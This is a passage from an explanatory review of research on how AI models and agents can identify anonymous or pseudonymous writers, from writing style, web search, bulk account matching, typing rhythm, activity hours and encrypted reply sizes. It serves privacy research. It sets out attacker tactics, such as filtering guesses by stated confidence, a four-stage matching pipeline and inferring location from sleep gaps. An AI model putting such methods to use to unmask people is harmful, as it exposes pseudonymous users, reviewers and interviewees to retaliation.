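In the Reddit test, the models had to give a username, not a legal name, and each comment had already appeared on Reddit with its username attached. The danger is to people who keep a second account for things they don't want to connect with the first. All the comments had at least 200 words, and the team chose forums where long posts are common, so the 31% doesn't apply to a typical short reply. Accuracy varied greatly by forum. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of the comments in a forum for C++ programmers,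 but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions.

### Whom the models recognize

The most important factor is how much text by or about a person was probably in the model's training data. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can look this up, so Desai and colleagues used public proxies. They counted ratings on the book site Goodreads for fiction writers, and posts and comments in the same forum over a year for Reddit users.

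| Writers | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction: no Goodreads profile | 0% | 4% |
| Fiction: under 100 ratings | 3% | 18% |
| Fiction: 100–999 ratings | 9% | 24% |
| Fiction: 1,000–10,000 ratings | 21% | 50% |
| Fiction: over 10,000 ratings | 91% | 100% |
| Reddit: no posts in the forum that year | 0% | 2% |
| Reddit: 1–50 posts | 7% | 13% |
| Reddit: 51–200 posts | 18% | 33% |
| Reddit: 201–500 posts | 29% | 54% |
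| Reddit: over 500 posts | 36% | 69% |

The researchers found a better predictor, which they call the familiarity rating. It is a model's own score, from 0 to 3, for how well it knows a person. The model gets only the name or username, without any text, and the researchers average two answers. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it had rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it had rated 3. On Reddit, if one picks at random an account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting activity 78% of the time.

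A reviewer's success in their field, measured by number of papers and citations, had almost no relation to how often Fable 5.2 named them, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.11. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.31, with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text.

People could use the rating to check their own exposure, but a low score doesn't guarantee that a model can't name them. Opus 5.5 correctly named 6 of 16 Nature-family reviewers whom it had rated as unfamiliar (below 1.5). Gemini 4 Argon's ratings were especially unhelpful on Reddit, where more than half of its correct answers were accounts it had rated below 1.5.

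#### Can a model imitate the people it recognizes?

A further experiment helps separate familiarity with a name from familiarity with how the person writes. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked it to write two comments in that user's style, and then asked Opus 5.5 who had written them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, compared with 4% of those it had rated as familiar but failed to identify. The model has evidently stored a profile of what some users write, which it can use to imitate them as well as recognize them. Only the model judged the imitations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would fool a person.

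#### Length, self-citation and reasoning

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had only about 30 stories, and better-known authors may have written more of the long ones. Still, the pattern fits McArdle's experience that the model needed a minimum amount of text. Her three thresholds show how much that minimum can vary among one person's texts.

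Academics also reveal who they are by citing their own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the public journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of the others. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so about three quarters of its correct answers came from reviews without one. Reviewers who avoid citing themselves can still be identified from other, less obvious clues.

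More reasoning before answering helps a model mostly with people who are only slightly familiar to it. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had rated as very familiar, accuracy was about 88% at the lowest reasoning setting and 89% at the highest. On accounts it had rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. That group had only 19 accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Argon also improved most on such accounts. This may be because faint memories take more reasoning to retrieve, as other researchers have found with obscure facts. If so, anyone willing to pay for more computation can identify more people with the same model.

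### How much is topic and how much is style?

A model might name a paper's author simply because few people work on the subject. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language technology that Pangram classed as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each paper's topic and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, one early-career and one senior. One of the two was a co-author for 12% of the papers. The figure was 53% when the model was given the title and abstract instead of the keywords. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, one of its two names was right for 76%.

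The broad topic alone therefore explains little. The difference between 53% and 76% is harder to interpret. It can't all be credited to style, because the full text also contains the datasets, the methods and the authors' citations of their own earlier work. An abstract already contains some of the authors' prose and their exact research question. The sample is also small, so the difference amounts to only eight papers.

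Peer reviews give a cleaner comparison, because the reviewer didn't choose the paper's topic or write its abstract. Among journal reviews that Pangram had not flagged as AI-generated, Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer for 2% when it had only the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and for 28% when it had the review itself. Nearly all the useful evidence was therefore in the review, though that again includes opinions and favorite references as well as phrasing. When a model rewrites a text to disguise its style, accuracy falls but not to zero, which suggests that both style and content contribute.

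Stevens calls his jiu-jitsu test "a pure stylometric exercise", and it comes closer to that than most because he had written so little about the sport. But in the text he also explains at some length why he prefers a slow, methodical win to a flashy one, which is a clue about how he thinks. To isolate style, a researcher would have to remove names and specialist content from the texts and repeat the test, as *Truesight* proposes. Desai and colleagues' results show that current models can name authors from new text, but not how well they could do so from style alone.

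### What stated confidence is worth to an attacker

Fable 5.2's guesses can be useful even though its accuracy averaged only 27% on the four kinds of public text, because its stated confidence separates the right guesses from the wrong ones well. The model gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right.

For every 1,000 texts, that means about 250 confident answers, of which 217 are right. The other 750 answers include only about 53 correct ones. An attacker who ignores them raises precision from 27% to 87% and loses a fifth of the correct names. Lee found, by contrast, that most models' confidence was useless or misleading when they guessed age and gender. Recognizing a particular writer may be more clear-cut for a model than judging a writer's age.

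The models differed greatly in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Both Claude models were underconfident. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was at least 25% confident on 72% of the texts, but was right on only 7% of those.

Even without a reliable confidence figure, an attacker could ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, it gave the same username every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers were right. Its wrong guesses tended to change from run to run.

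However, the 87% depends on who wrote the texts, and the test set was full of researchers, published authors and regular Reddit users. Suppose an employer collects 1,000 anonymous reviews by former staff, and the model can confidently recognize only ten of the writers. If it also gives 33 confident wrong names, as it did per 1,000 texts in the test, then 33 of the 43 people who come under suspicion are innocent. The rate of confident errors could well be different for such writers, but an employer who relied on the published 87% would make the base-rate mistake.

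### Do the models' explanations explain anything?

Piper called the reasons that models gave for naming her "absolute nonsense". Claude's reason was that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by calculation, which Piper has often written about) famously love the film she had reviewed, though she doubts that they do. ChatGPT's was that her college essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. She concludes that the models respond to tiny habits of prose and make up their explanations afterwards.

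Desai and colleagues found that most of the factual claims in the models' explanations were correct. They took 20,000 explanations that Opus 5.5, Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek had given for 5,000 of the ICML reviews, and extracted the claims checkable against outside sources, such as what a researcher had published. Argon then checked the claims from 2,000 of those reviews with Google searches and found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess.

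This conflicts with Piper's account less than it seems to. The models' explanations contained on average only 0.42 checkable claims, because they mostly described the review itself or speculated about its author. ChatGPT's remark about the future policy writer would not have counted as checkable. Also, some of the claims Argon checked were its own, and the sample left out Fable 5.2.

More importantly, a claim can be true without being the reason for the guess. Suppose a model recognizes a reviewer by an odd way of using semicolons, then writes that the review shows expertise in kernel methods, on which this person has published. The statement is true, but the model would have given the same name without that expertise. Although the prompt required observations before the name, they may not be the reason for it, since a model can favor a name before it writes its first observation.

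To test whether a model's answer depends on a clue, researchers can change the clue and see whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this in a related experiment, in which models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the first chatbots. But when the team changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of the model's verdicts on either the prose or the ideas changed, no more than when the team reran the same prompt. The dates were real and the argument was sensible, but the verdicts seldom depended on them.

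Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation pointed to a reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work than when it pointed to the general format of a review. A reader can therefore treat a vague explanation as a reason to doubt the guess, even if the specific ones don't describe what happened inside the model.

### Are people safe if they aren't well known?

Piper accepts that people who have published almost nothing under their own names are safe for now, but she thinks models will need less and less public text to identify someone. She predicts that within a year or two, a company will be able to paste an anonymous review from the employer-rating site Glassdoor into an AI and learn which former employee wrote it.

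Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, replies that Piper is a special case. She is the best-known writer in a particular style, so a model that recognizes only the style will still name her. He sees the Discord test as a sign of this, since the model mistook a friend's writing for Piper's. Mills has blogged under his own name and kept a Tumblr for more than ten years, yet Claude failed to name him from an entire post, even though he had accidentally left in his blog's title. He grants that models may one day identify anyone, but says nobody can tell whether this will take a month or a decade. He gives the example of AI-written fiction, which improved quickly in early 2025 but in his view has hardly improved since.

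Fame matters, as Mills says, but Fable 5.2 can also name people who are less well known than he suggests. Few ICML reviewers are famous outside their field, and it named them for more than half of their reviews. It also named the writers of 18% of the stories by authors with fewer than 100 Goodreads ratings, and the users behind a third of the comments by people who had posted 51 to 200 times in a forum over a year. These people have modest public records, as does Stevens, who had already found in April that he was identifiable.

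The results also bear on his doubts about progress. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released less than two months before Fable 5.2, had named only 3% of the stories by those little-read authors. That pace isn't a reliable guide to future progress, because Fable 5.2 is more expensive and did more reasoning in the main test. But Fable 5.2 still did better when both models ran at the same setting, so the extra reasoning doesn't explain all of the difference.

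For people with no public writing, the evidence supports Mills. Opus 5.5 did not name the writer of any of the 91 stories by people it had rated as unknown. In the five repeated runs, Fable 5.2 was consistently right on only 0.4% of the comments by users it had rated 0.

The same limit weakens Piper's Glassdoor prediction, at least as she puts it, because most people who review an employer have published very little. The prediction could still come true if a company gave the model a list of its former staff and the years of their emails it may have kept, then had it compare the emails with the review. The model wouldn't need to have learned their writing styles in training.

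## Can a model with web search link a pseudonymous account to a person?

Without web search, a model can recognize a writer from one text only if it learned something about that person in training. With web search, it can also name people it knows nothing about. Suppose a woman posts for three years under an invented username. In separate posts, she mentions that she works as a vet, names her town, and says that she moved there from Portugal and that she finished the local marathon. If the town has 60 vets and two of them are Portuguese, the staff pages of the local clinics and the list of marathon finishers may be enough to find her name. This method doesn't use her spelling or sentence rhythm, only facts she disclosed without meaning to reveal her identity.

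Lermen and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. These agents searched the web and checked what they found. The researchers needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts, removing names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that directly identified the owner, but keeping employers, universities, places and interests.

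From these summaries, the agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and it abstained on nearly all the others. Its precision was 90%, and each profile cost $1 to $4. It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, correctly naming 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people from a software careers forum, with one wrong answer. Without the direct identifiers, many of the career posts contained only general talk about the industry.

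The team could check answers only for people who had revealed who they were somewhere. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page has no reason to be vague about an employer, so their other posts may still give away such details after the link is deleted. Lermen and colleagues accept that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

### Interviews that were meant to be anonymous

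A more realistic test used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 scientists who discussed published work and had a model search the web for the publications. The model found them for six of the 24, in about four minutes and for less than $0.50 per interview. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with five authors only narrows the choice to five people.

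Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the team judged nine of the names correct. They rejected the other two because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also identified six scientists, using a different agent. Neither their paper nor Li's publishes names, so readers can't tell whether these were the same six.

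Nine is 27% of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, but only 7% of all 125 scientists. Two later studies searched for all 1,250 interviewees. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53 interviews (4.2%) that led to a specific person or a small group such as a paper's authors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, counted 43 (3.4%).

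Results like Wen and Li's also need a lot of checking. In the first run, the model had a confident answer for 124 interviews, but for 60 of them it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times and kept an identification only if the same name came up at least three times. This removes random errors, but not mistakes that the model makes repeatedly. No participant has confirmed any of the identifications in these studies.

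When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that their answers would not be attributed to them. Some of the scientists had admitted to weak technical skills or criticized their colleagues.

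Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked, and it identified one person. They could confirm the answer because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the user down to a broad group. It also identified 10 people from 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. The researchers had picked histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. They say their cases can't establish how often such identification would succeed in practice.

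### Does the agent find the person or already know them?

An agent with web search may still guess a name from what it learned in training and use the search only to confirm it. To separate memory from search, Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves in a Reddit forum. They removed names and blocked search results from that forum. The five best of their 15 model setups each named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

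Three open-weight models could name 15% to 28% of the people without search. For one of these, Kimi K3, Wen and Li checked whether the name first appeared in the model's own queries or in the search results. In 22% of all interviews, the model correctly named someone whose name it had typed into a query before any result could have supplied it. In another 19%, it correctly named someone whose name had first appeared in the results. When they ran the model again without search, it still named 81% of the first group but only 25% of the second. Search therefore let Kimi K3 name many people it could not have named from memory, but about half of its successes started from a guess. The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra, at its high reasoning setting, relied on search much more.

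The hard part was getting the right person into the search results, which no setup did for more than 53% of the interviews. When the right person's name did appear, the models gave it as their answer about nine times out of ten.

It is harder to tell how much memory contributed to the Hacker News results. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't explain all of them, because more reasoning improved results on related tasks. This argument is weak, because Desai and colleagues found that extra reasoning also helps models recall people who are only slightly familiar to them.

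### Matching accounts in bulk

An agent handles one account at a time and relies on a search engine that nobody outside the company can inspect. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a four-stage system that compares two large sets of profiles. An employer could use it to find job applicants' pseudonymous accounts from their LinkedIn pages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
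| Extract | Everything a user has posted, or a LinkedIn page | A short profile with facts such as jobs, places and interests |
| Search | One profile, and the profiles of all the candidates | A shortlist of the most similar candidates |
| Reason | The profile and the shortlist | The best match, or none |
| Calibrate | Each proposed match | A score that determines whether to keep the match or abstain |

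The search stage converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed by a model so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings takes little enough computation to do for tens of thousands of candidates, but the right one often ranks second or tenth. So a slower model that needs more computation reads only the shortlist. In the last stage, the attacker chooses how certain a match must be.

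The team compared the system with an updated version of the attack on the Netflix ratings. This attack counts shared attributes and gives more weight to rare ones. The table shows recall at 99% precision in tests where every person searched for had a true match among the candidates.

| Task | Candidates | Older method | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
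| From a user's posts in Reddit's main film forum to their posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| From a Reddit user's older comments to their newer ones, at least a year later | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% |

On the LinkedIn task, the first two stages alone reached 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist. The comparison with the older method is somewhat unfair, because that method could use only 332 fixed attributes, such as programming languages, companies and cities, while the new system read free-form profiles. The 45.1% may also be high, since a separate analysis in the paper, with the same number of candidates, gives 33% at the same precision.

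#### Why careers are easier to match than film tastes

A programmer's LinkedIn page and posts describe the same career. Few people have worked at the same two companies, studied at the same university and moved to the same city, so a handful of matching details can identify someone. These users had also linked their two profiles themselves.

On the film task, the system received only film titles, ratings and dates, and it had to estimate most of the ratings from the tone of the comments. For nearly half of the users, only one film appeared in both sets of posts, and thousands of people may have discussed a popular film in the same year. Recall at 99% precision was 1.2% for users with one shared film and 17% for those with ten or more. A real attacker would also read anything else people had revealed in the forums, so the 2.8% result reflects film tastes alone and is probably too low for film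 fans in general.

#### When the text is about somebody else

News reports are harder still, because they contain many facts about other people and few about the reporter. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tried to identify journalists by their writing style. Their agent, built on the older model GPT-4.1, searched for journalists who might have written an article and collected samples of their work. It then compared the article with the samples, using measurements such as sentence length, punctuation and the number of different words, and the model's own description of the style.

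With web search alone, the agent attributed no articles correctly. Its list of 20 possible authors included the real one for only 1.2% of the articles, so comparing styles could rarely identify the author. When Zhang and Zhang supplied a database of journalists and their earlier articles, the list included the right author for 78% of the articles. Even then, the agent's first choice was right for only 7.8% of them, and one of its top three was right for 15.6%.

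The method worked better when it checked whether one suspect had written an article. With 500 earlier articles by that person, it reached an F1 score of 0.827. But the suspect had written half of the test articles, a far higher share than an investigator would find in a newspaper's whole archive. Current models can name many authors from a single text, so the failure with web search is weak evidence of what they could do with news articles. It is consistent with Wen and Li's finding that an agent can do little unless its search turns up the right person.

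### What happens when most people have no match

In the table above, every person searched for had an account to find. Most people with a LinkedIn page have never posted on Hacker News, and for them any match is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have a matching account. Among those people, *r* is recall and *w* is the share matched to the wrong account. *f* is the share of people without a matching account who get matched to one anyway.

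Take *r* as 45% and *w* as 0.5%, close to the results on the LinkedIn task, and assume that *f* is also 0.5%. An attacker who searches for 10,000 people would then get these results:

| People who have an account | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 10 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |

The system performs equally well in every row, but the number of correct matches falls from row to row while the number of wrong matches stays the same. An attacker can respond by setting a stricter threshold, but will then find fewer people.

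For the Reddit comments from different years, Lermen and colleagues report that at 90% precision, recall stays at 9% or more even if only one person in 10,000 has a match. This claim goes further than the data allow. At that base rate, 9% recall means nine right matches per million searches, so 90% precision allows only one wrong match. The team ran only 5,000 searches for people with no match, so its estimate must rest on finding no wrong matches among them at the strictest threshold. Finding none in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of wrong matches as high as one in 1,700, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

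The number of candidates matters less. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 90% with 10 candidates to 68% with 1,000 and 55% with 89,000. The team extended the trend to estimate about 45% with a million candidates, but did not test a pool that large.

#### Evidence from other groups of people

Lermen and colleagues argue that models will identify a smaller share of ordinary users, but that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. Wen and Li's results support this. Averaged over their 15 setups, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with large casts. Of the confident answers, 90% were right for professors and 48% for actors. These figures imply about six wrong names per 100 interviews in both groups. Confident answers were less reliable for actors almost entirely because the models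 correctly identified so few of them. A steady error rate therefore doesn't protect innocent people in groups that are hard to identify.

The largest field test to date had a much lower success rate. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find named people in anonymized Google searches, which EU law requires Google to share with competing search engines. They compiled public profiles of 98,501 people, mostly speakers and other participants at conferences and sports events. A model then looked for searches from the right region and week that matched a profile, such as a search for the login page of the person's employer while they were traveling.

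The team sent Alphabet 1,972 suspected matches to compare with the names on the accounts. Alphabet confirmed 93 and rejected 1,118, and the rest were at least partly unclear. Among the matches Alphabet could judge, precision was 5.7% overall, 11.3% when a person had reviewed the model's suggestions, and 5.2% without review.

This was harder than linking an account, because the anonymization had split people's histories into groups of at most three searches. Alphabet also funded the study, though it had no part in designing it or carrying out the attacks. But in this test, unlike the others, attackers started from ordinary public information about a large number of people, and nearly all their answers were checked against account records. About 1% of the people targeted got a confirmed wrong match, and fewer than 0.1% got a right one.

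### Is the model more skilled or just cheaper?

Lermen and colleagues argue that models threaten pseudonymous accounts mainly by lowering the cost of an investigation. Their system uses clues that a skilled investigator would also notice. Most people were protected because nobody would spend hours on an unimportant account, but at $1 to $4 per attempt, someone can investigate thousands of accounts.

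The low price is well supported, since Li paid even less per interview. The comparison with human skill is less certain, because Lermen and colleagues did not ask human investigators to identify the same profiles. d'Entremont and colleagues describe an earlier exercise for Britain's Office for National Statistics that gives some idea of human performance. Researchers spent about three hours per person searching the web for 50 people in an anonymized survey, and correctly matched six using open sources. The task was too different to compare success rates directly, but three hours of skilled work clearly costs far more than $4.

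Some results suggest that models also have an advantage in skill. In Wen and Li's test, open-weight models recalled more people from memory than any investigator could. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 subscribers and only two slightly altered ratings for each. Given plain-language instructions, GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79% of the time, versus 56% to 60% for the original specialized method. Claude 4.5 did so only 53% of the time, so the advantage depended on the model.

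The price per attempt can also be misleading. For the Hacker News users, $1 to $4 per profile comes to $1.50 to $6 per correct name. In the Google test, the labor alone cost about €105 per correct match, because the team had to go through more than 1,000 people to find one. The team also relied on Alphabet to confirm which matches were right. An outside attacker would have had nearly 2,000 names, most of them wrong, and would have needed to investigate each one or act on them without checking.

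## What can be learned from typing rhythm and response timing?

Unlike the methods described so far, timing can be informative even to an observer who can't read the text. The web page or app in which a person types can time every key press, and the company running the service has the time of every message. An eavesdropper on the network can time the pieces of a model's reply as they arrive, even though encryption hides the text.

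### Typing rhythm

Keystroke dynamics is the timing pattern of key presses and releases. The basic measurements are hold time, meaning how long a key stays down, and flight time, the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. Suppose that someone types "mum" with these timings, in thousandths of a second:

| Key | Pressed at | Released at | Hold time | Flight time to next key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
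| m | 0 | 95 | 95 | 65 |
| u | 160 | 240 | 80 | 70 |
| m | 310 | 400 | 90 | – |

Fast typists often press the next key before they release the last one, which makes the flight time negative. The timings from three letters reveal very little, but a paragraph yields hundreds of them.

Security systems use typing rhythm to check that the person at the keyboard is the owner of the account. They can mistakenly accept an impostor or reject the owner, and a stricter threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (Amin and Di Iorio, 2025) compares three methods partly by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds are equally common.

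An error rate that is acceptable for a login check can be too high for identifying an anonymous typist. At an equal error rate of 5%, a company that compares the typist with 10,000 users will probably match the right one, but it will also match about 500 others. The company also needs an earlier sample of the person's typing. Typing rhythm is therefore better for confirming a suspicion, such as that two accounts belong to one person, than for identifying an unknown person.

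### Illness and mood

Typing can also show signs of illness. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, a review of 41 studies, includes 25 on Parkinson's disease, with 3,791 patients. Parkinson's slows movement, causes tremor and often affects one side of the body more than the other. *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* explains that these symptoms can lead to longer hold times, longer delays between keys and a difference between the hands when typing.

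Programs that detect Parkinson's disease from typing vary widely in accuracy. In *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson's Disease via Natural Typing Interaction*, Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues analyzed the ordinary typing of 52 people, 25 of whom had Parkinson's, on their laptops at home. Their program flagged 73% of the patients and cleared 69% of the others, according to *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology to Measure Free-Living Symptom*. The same review reports 96% and 97% for a program by Adams and colleagues.

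Neither program would work well for secretly testing a chatbot's users, because too few of them would have early Parkinson's. If 1% did, only about 2% of the users flagged by the first program would have the disease, and about 24% of those flagged by the second. An insurer or advertiser might still find a list of flagged users useful, since it would contain more patients than a random list of the same length.

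The evidence on mood is much thinner. The ten studies of psychiatric disorders in the first review had 374 patients in total, and one compared 11 people with bipolar disorder to eight others over two months. Studies this small can't establish whether a chat service could recognize a user's low mood from typing.

### Which chat services record typing?

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, drew criticism in early 2025 because its privacy policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data it collected, as reported in Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*. South Korea's intelligence service then announced that a technical check had found DeepSeek collecting this data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS*. DeepSeek told the country's privacy regulator the opposite, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data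 policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). It said that it had never collected such data anywhere and had added the clause too early, while still designing the service. The article adds that the company has removed the clause.

DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on February 10, lists no data category named after typing and states that the service is not designed to process biometric data. Broad categories such as "Device and Network Personal Data" could still cover typing rhythm.

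ChatGPT's web page runs a program that tracks keystroke timing, mouse speed, idle time and pasting, according to *Cloudflare Reads Your React State Before You Can Type* (2026), a blog post about the page's code. The program runs alongside Turnstile, the internet company Cloudflare's tool for distinguishing people from bots, and probably has a similar purpose. Cloudflare promises in its *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* not to use Turnstile's signals to identify or profile anyone. But the typing program's labels contain "oai", which suggests that it belongs to OpenAI. If so, Cloudflare's promise doesn't apply to it.

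Recording of this kind may become common across the web. Cloudflare now also sells Precursor, which monitors mouse movements and keyboard timing throughout a visit to a website (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare says Precursor studies only the rhythm of typing, not which keys people press, and doesn't tie the data to anyone's identity (BrianFagioli, *Cloudflare Precursor Watches Your Mouse and Keyboard*).

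Outside companies may also be able to observe what happens on a chat page. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 20 chatbots and found that four used Microsoft Clarity, a session replay tool that records visits so the site's owner can play them back. Three of the four (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable conversation text to Clarity. The team searched the traffic for conversations and identities but not for keystroke timing, so the study doesn't show whether these sites sent timing data too.

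None of this evidence suggests that chat services pass typing rhythm to their models. A model normally receives the finished message without any record of how long the user took to write it. A company could add timing data to the model's context, as it can with the local time, but there is no public sign that any do.

### Hours of activity

Message times are easier to collect than keystrokes, and an eavesdropper can often record them too. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of an encrypted messaging app, where someone who watches only the volume and timing of the traffic can gradually work out a user's sleep schedule and social habits.

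A long daily gap in activity is the most useful clue, because it usually means the user is asleep. Suppose an account is silent from 06:00 to 14:00 Universal Time every day for several months. If the user sleeps from 11 at night to 7 in the morning, the local time is seven hours behind Universal Time, as it is in California in summer. If the gap moves by an hour when American clocks change, the user is more likely to be in California than in Arizona, where most clocks stay the same all year. But a nurse in London who works nights and sleeps from 7 in the morning to 3 in the afternoon would have the same gap in summer. The language of the messages or the user's internet address would usually show which location is right.

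Differences between a user's weekday and weekend activity suggest a work pattern. Someone who asks about spreadsheets from nine to five and about recipes on Saturdays probably has an office job. Activity that follows school hours and holidays can similarly hint at age, and a company that predicts its users' ages can include it among its signals.

But guesses about age from activity times can be badly wrong, because one person's messages are not independent evidence. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that minors send 2% of their weekday messages during school hours, while adults send 30%. A user has sent 20 weekday messages, none of them during school hours. If each message counts as separate evidence, the probability that this user is a minor rises from 10% to about 99%.

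Now suppose that one adult in five has a job that rules out chatting during the day, such as driving a bus, and so has the same habits as the minors. Out of 1,000 users, about 67 minors and 121 adults would then have a record like this one. The probability that the user is a minor would be only about 36%, and more messages would hardly change it. A company that overlooked these adults would be almost certain that the user was a minor, even though most users with such a record would be adults.

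### Traces of typing in finished text

The timing is lost when a user sends a message, but the text can still contain signs of how the user produced it. A model can detect these without any help from the company.

Many typing slips depend on the keyboard layout. Someone who types "wprk" for "work" probably hit the key next to "o" on an English-style layout. German keyboards swap "y" and "z", so a German using an American keyboard may write "zou" for "you". The double quotation mark and the "@" sign trade places between British and American keyboards, so @hello@ in place of "hello" suggests a British typist on a machine with American settings. These slips reflect the keyboard a person is used to, which doesn't always match where they are now.

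Autocorrect tends to replace a misspelling with a real word, so a correctly spelled word that makes no sense suggests a phone. A word that sounds like the right one, such as "there" for "their", may come from dictation or poor spelling. These clues can be inconclusive. In the boiler message from the start, "tmrw" suggests a phone, but most phones would have capitalized the opening "hiya". The writer may have turned off automatic capitalization or been using a laptop.

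Pasted text often contains curly quotation marks, odd line breaks or a sudden change of style. If a clumsy question is followed by three polished paragraphs, the user probably copied the paragraphs from somewhere. A model that treats pasted text as the user's own will infer the original writer's attributes instead of the user's.

Some medical studies of typing count how often people press the backspace key. A chat page could record this too, but a model can't recover it from the finished message, which leaves out everything the user deleted.

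### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

The third kind of timing is that of the model's reply. Chat services usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, so the user can start reading at once. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its length, because an encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore record the size of each piece and the delays between them. The eavesdropper often already has the user's internet address, so even a rough idea of the topic can be sensitive.

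Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first showed how much packet sizes can reveal in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). Many services then sent one token at a time, so a reply containing "I have an itchy rash" would reveal the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5, counting the space before each word. Many sentences fit those lengths, but chatbots write in a predictable style, and a language model trained on their replies can guess which sentence is likely. Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 29% of replies accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. They listed 11 of 16 services as vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

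Several providers then began adding random padding or sending tokens in groups, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the 2024 method as no longer effective. But the overall pattern of a reply can reveal its topic even when the exact words cannot be recovered.

#### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted replies can reveal a chat's topic. They sent each of 28 models from commercial providers 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each question many times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to recognize the money laundering chats from the sizes and timing of the replies.

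The researchers scored each attack by its precision averaged over all levels of recall, with 100% as a perfect score. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. Scores were lower for Amazon's and Google's models, from 71% to 84%, possibly because some of them sent many tokens at a time.

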